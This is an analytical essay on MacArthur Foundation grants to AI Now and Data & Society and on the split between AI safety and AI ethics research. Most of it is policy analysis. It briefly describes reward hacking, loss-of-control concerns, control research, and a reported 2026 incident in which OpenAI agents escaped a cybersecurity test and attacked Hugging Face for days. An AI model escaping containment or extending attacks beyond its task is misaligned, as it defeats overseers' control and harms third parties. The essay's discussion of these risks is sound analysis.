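General support can't be traced to particular publications the way a project grant can. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018) lists both *Litigating Algorithms* and *Anatomy of an AI System*, a large map with a long essay, among the institute's recent publications. A MacArthur project grant supported *Litigating Algorithms*. *Anatomy of an AI System* came out while the institute was receiving general support from MacArthur, as did everything else it produced that year.

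AI Now's framework for algorithmic impact assessments is a more important example. Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker published it in April 2018. An algorithmic impact assessment is a review that a public agency carries out of a system that makes or guides decisions about people, ideally before buying it. Under their framework, the agency would:

- examine the system's possible effects on fairness, bias and the communities concerned;
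- let outside researchers study it over time;
- tell the public which systems it uses or plans to use;
- invite comments from the public;
- give people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment or an unfair use of the system.

Canada's federal government adopted a requirement with the same name in its directive on automated decisions, which took effect in 2019. Officials answer a questionnaire that places a system in one of four impact levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. The Canadian assessment relies more on officials' own answers than AI Now's proposal did. Canada was developing it at about the same time as AI Now's proposal, so the shared name does not show how much AI Now, let alone its funders, influenced it.

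Data & Society took up the same subject in *Assembling Accountability* (2021), by Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Ranjit Singh, Elish and Jacob Metcalf. They compared impact assessments in other fields, such as environmental protection, and identified ten components that any such process needs, including who carries out the assessment, who can demand changes and how people obtain redress. Their main worry was that the "impacts" an organisation chooses to measure may differ from the harms people suffer, so a company could complete its assessment properly while the harm continued.

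MacArthur's 2020 general support grant was probably active when that report appeared, and some of the money may have paid for it. Elish's involvement suggests that MacArthur's earlier funding also had a delayed effect, since she had worked on an initiative it funded years before. Neither connection shows that a particular sum produced the report.

An evaluation of the whole programme could have helped with this problem. In 2022 the MacArthur Foundation said it had hired Social Policy Research Associates as its evaluation partner and would publish findings as they became available. Neither the page with that statement nor the current strategy page reports any findings from the firm, and the current page no longer names an evaluator.

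### Who sets the agenda

Capital Research Center, a conservative group that monitors charities, accuses MacArthur of spending a conservative businessman's fortune on left-wing causes. Its main examples come from criminal justice, climate, voting and the media, so they provide little direct evidence about AI research. But the foundation's 2022 strategy had openly political aims, including building power for marginalised groups and supporting new regulation. A researcher who thought AI regulation was mostly harmful would have had little reason to expect an invitation to apply.

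One of its examples does bear on whether MacArthur tries to control the organisations it funds. According to the Capital Research Center, the foundation withheld $625,000 in approved support from San Francisco's district attorney in August 2024 because her office was jailing too many people. That money was for a programme specifically meant to reduce jail populations, which is quite different from general support for a research institute. But the decision shows that MacArthur will withdraw funding when a grantee's decisions go against its goals, and other grantees may notice.

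A foundation can steer the work it funds without giving instructions. It can choose organisations that already agree with it, and an institute that wants its grant renewed can drift towards the foundation's interests without being asked. Staff from MacArthur and the Ford Foundation also attended the 2019 *Litigating Algorithms* workshop. Their presence doesn't show that they influenced the report, but it does show that MacArthur was closer to the work than a donor who only sends money.

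MacArthur's defence is that foundations can support work that companies and governments have little reason to fund. Palfrey wrote in *Countering the AI Arms Race* that foundations' "resources and independence" let them back ideas and communities that others might overlook. Sears similarly argued for funding work that other funders "cannot or will not" support because it is against their interests. A sponsored article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Putting the Public Interest in Front of Technology* also called for more funding of independent AI research.

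The defence is strongest for general support, because the institute decides what to study after it has the money. General support also makes it easier to turn down company funding, as AI Now does. Data & Society received money from Microsoft, danah boyd's employer, when it was starting out. An institute that studies technology companies has a conflict of interest if it depends on them for money. MacArthur doesn't sell AI systems, so its grants don't create that conflict.

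MacArthur still has influence when it gives general support, because it chooses who gets the money and whether to renew it. MacArthur already wanted to explore national security and geopolitics when it made its flexible 2025 grant to AI Now. The foundation may have chosen AI Now because the institute was moving in that direction, or the prospect of money may have encouraged the move.

AI Now and Data & Society may well have influenced MacArthur on audits and assessments. AI Now published its framework in 2018 and Data & Society its report in 2021, years before MacArthur made evaluation, auditing and accountability central to its own strategy.

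## How this funding relates to AI safety

MacArthur's grants to the two institutes count as AI safety funding only if the term covers any effort to stop AI systems from harming people. When the foundation gave AI Now general support in 2017, it listed "critical infrastructure and safety" among the institute's subjects. But many people in the field called AI safety worry most about advanced systems that nobody can control, and the foundation is wary of that subject. Sears and Castleberry write that company leaders alternate between claiming that AI will cure the world's problems and claiming that it threatens "the future of humanity". They advise readers to judge such claims by the power the companies stand to gain.

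### Two meanings of safety

Researchers who worry about loss of control fear that an AI system itself might pursue a goal its developers never intended and get around their attempts to correct it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces much of the technical work to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The problems in that paper included reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task, and how people can supervise systems whose work they can't easily check.

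AI Now uses an older meaning of "safety". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) defines it the way engineers of nuclear plants and aircraft do, as preventing a system from having hazardous effects on its surroundings. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, was a safety engineer at OpenAI until 2021.

This kind of engineering starts with how much risk a society will accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of ordinary life. He thought experts should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide which were acceptable. Engineers then translate the limit into failure rates. On one common scale, a protective function at the strictest level may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed, and at the loosest level once in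 ten. Finally, they write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system meets its limit in a particular setting.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they keep the terms of safety engineering but abandon its method. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, uses a safety case to help set a target, although in engineering the target comes first. They also object to testing general-purpose models on general tasks and then using them for military work. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

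The argument is strong for military systems, where the use is known and a failure can kill people. It is weaker when companies and safety organisations are grouped together as pushing for faster adoption. Roytburg and Miller list support for a 2023 moratorium on AI research as common ground between the safety and ethics communities. Failure rates are also difficult to set for behaviour that nobody anticipated, which is what researchers who study loss of control worry about. Khlaaf and Myers West call such fears speculative.

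The two readings differ sharply on a 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said the story of machines going rogue was a distraction from the real problem. In her view, "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data. She may well be right about that, but poor containment explains only how the agents got out, not why they carried on for days with an attack nobody had asked for. The incident makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as purely hypothetical.

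AI Now's military research mostly concerns systthat armed forces already use. In 2026 the institute and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, published a visual project on how AI is changing warfare. The AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* describes militaries as handing life-and-death decisions to flawed technologies. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI could reduce work that once took hours or days to seconds. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf had earlier called speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting", given how inaccurate the models are. An officer with seconds to approve a target would be a good example of Elish's moral crumple zone. MacArthur's $2 million grant is meant to expand the institute's military research.

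Data & Society has paid more attention to who decides what counts as harm. Its main study of safety testing, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), is about red-teaming, in which people look for a system's weaknesses by deliberately trying to make it fail. The study was done with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance and draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. It covers when to red-team and who should take part, and also whose interests the exercise protects and whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used".

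The MacArthur Foundation's *Red Teaming for Public Interest AI* highlights the study's observations that red-teaming can do more good during a system's development than afterward, and that it can teach participants about the limits of AI tools. Khlaaf and Myers West are more dismissive, arguing that AI red-teaming ignores the setting in which harm would occur and so cannot show that a system is safe enough for critical uses. MacArthur therefore supports two institutes that disagree about the value of one of the most common safety tests.

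### Shared methods, different tests

Both camps want people outside the companies to evaluate and audit AI systems. They tend to look for different failures, though, so passing one camp's tests is weak evidence that a system would pass the other's. For example, a model that refuses to help build a biological weapon may still rank job applicants by race.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that most safety frameworks published by leading AI companies require action when a model might help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or escape control, but have no similar trigger for discrimination. Oduro works at Data & Society. The two exceptions they found are NVIDIA's framework, which sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results from ordinary use.

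Some of the tools could serve both sides. Founders Pledge, which funds work on the risks of frontier AI, gave the EvalEval Coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard where policymakers can compare evaluation results. The 400-member coalition built a common format for those results, which could presumably be used for bias tests as easily as for weapons tests. Roytburg and Miller also suggest that auditors could use interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, to find out why a system discriminates.

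The Partnership on AI tried to bring the two concerns into one organisation. Sears, who held MacArthur's seat on its first board, later became vice chair, according to the World Economic Forum's *Eric Sears*. An old board list from the Partnership on AI includes people from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, alongside the American Civil Liberties Union and PolicyLink, an advocacy group for racial and economic equity. The staff included separate programme leads for safety-critical AI and for fairness, transparency and accountability.

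MacArthur has come closest to addressing the risks of advanced AI through its national security grants. Sears's *Prioritizing Safety and Rights in AI Technology* describes grants to the Council on Foreign Relations and the University of Cambridge for new approaches to AI governance and foreign policy. New America and Kaiji received money to find alternatives to the idea of an AI arms race between the US and China. The Brennan Center, a legal institute, works on oversight of AI in domestic security. Slowing an arms race could also reduce the risk of losing control of advanced AI, since rushed competitors have less time for testing. However, the reasons Sears gives for the grants are democracy, human rights and the public interest.

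None of the grants Sears describes is for technical research on controlling advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, studies the risks of foundation models, the large models on which companies build many products. But Sears doesn't name it as a grantee, and its *AI Risk Reduction Initiative* credits a different funder, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

### The difference in money

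Funders focused on AI safety now spend far more than MacArthur has given the two institutes. One such funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, or more than $11 million a day. MacArthur's grants to both institutes since 2014 total $9.15 million, including the sums announced in 2026.

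That compares a whole programme with two grantees, but the gap between single organisations is also large. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab that studies how to control AI systems that might work against their developers. That is over $35 million a year, while Data & Society spent $6.67 million on all its work in the year to May 2025. Humanity AI's ten foundations together plan to give about $100 million a year on average, roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

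Coefficient Giving mentions neither institute in its update, but it names only a few of its grantees there. The institutes' largest known supporters are general foundations such as Ford, Mellon and Sloan. A safety funder is unlikely to give AI Now much, because AI Now's staff often attack the idea that AI could cause extinction.

Humanity AI could in principle fund work that interests both camps, because security is one of its five focus areas. The MacArthur Foundation describes the aim as holding those who build and use AI "to the highest standards to keep people safe and secure". But the $10 million open call that Humanity AI (2026) announced on 10 September covered only education, labour and the economy, and the humanities, arts and culture, leaving out security and democracy.

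Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) let applicants request between $75,000 and $1 million over up to three years. The money could pay for evaluations that focus on overlooked communities, or for audits of whether AI systems work as intended. Proposals that were mainly research were ineligible, which would exclude most laboratory work on loss of control and the kind of purely academic study Data & Society often produces.

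### The distraction argument

Critics of AI safety often say that talk of extinction draws attention, money and talented people away from harms that AI already causes. Because those harms fall disproportionately on marginalised groups, Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. According to the AI Now Institute, its co-executive director, Amba Kak, has said that doomsday warnings let AI companies present themselves as the only ones able to solve problems they created. Her colleague Boyan Milanov sees the companies' calls for regulation as attempts to set their own standards.

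The opposite worry is that work on bias neglects the gravest risks. Silva and Oduro criticise this view and quote two of its well-known proponents. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. The reasoning is that even a small chance of human extinction may outweigh a certain but limited harm. But people who accept this can still disagree about how likely extinction is and whether anything done now would make it less likely.

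A third position is that people needn't choose between current and future AI risks. *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the editorial, asks why society shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

The distraction argument also depends on claims about cause and effect, which Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) examined one at a time in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One version holds that talk of extinction creates hype and attracts investment. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then led to more concern about extinction. Even if the talk did attract investment, proponents of the argument would still have to show that this took attention from present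 harms. They were more sympathetic to the complaint that technology executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from such harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most in the US and the rest in the UK. Participants in the main treatment groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, which covered AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, depending on the group. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

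The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they had read. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where ratings of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

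This is good evidence against the idea that people have room for only one worry about AI. It is much weaker evidence about foundations and governments, whose budgets are limited in a way that public concern is not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly says that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulation.

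The funding gap doesn't settle that question either, because Coefficient Giving also supports biosecurity, global health and farm animal welfare, and money it withheld from AI safety might have gone to those causes rather than to AI Now. As for political attention, Kak said in September 2026 that the news about AI safety and regulation had opened "a really important policy opportunity". If she was right, alarm about advanced AI can help AI Now even though the institute thinks much of that alarm is mistaken.

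### How separate the two fields are

Research on advanced AI has grown. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, by which time they outnumbered ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race.

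Some of that contrast comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro put each paper in a single category and defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would count as ethics however its authors described it. Safety's rising share also doesn't mean that ethics research shrank, since the total number of papers nearly tripled.

Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped collaborations among 4,564 authors who had written at least two. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They could connect 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers to each other within five co-author links, compared with 21.5% if the labels "safety" and "ethics" had been assigned at random.

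They also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes from one field to the other. But when field labels were assigned at random, the share was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which has little to do with the divide between the fields. About half of the authors they mapped had used terms from both fields, so the fields overlap more in subject matter than in collaboration.

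Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) that the boundary depends partly on how people define safety. They reviewed 383 papers and sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noisy or unusual data that causes a system to make mistakes, followed by a lack of monitoring. Undesirable behaviour, which includes resisting correction, was the rarest. They worry that equating safety with existential risk excludes researchers with other motives and turns people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

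Their broader definition would include much of what MacArthur funds at AI Now. It also fits Khlaaf's view that AI should draw on established safety engineering, and it doesn't require rejecting research on loss of control. But their search was bound to find a broad field because its terms included "robust" as well as "safe". It also ended in November 2023 and left out most work that had not been peer reviewed, including much of what AI companies and online safety forums publish.

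### Allies and opponents on legislation

The two camps have sometimes been on the same side in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban threatened state rules on discrimination as well as those on catastrophic risk, so both camps had reason to oppose it. Kak spoke against it at a House hearing that month, and the Future of Life Institute also opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision.

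The alliance is less likely to hold on laws written specifically for catastrophic risk. Silva and Oduro cite 2025 documents from the governors of California and New York as signs that policy has shifted from harms to the public towards catastrophe. They object to that change in priorities, but someone could agree with them and still support both states' laws. Oduro's work on the paper also doesn't commit Data & Society to a position on either law.
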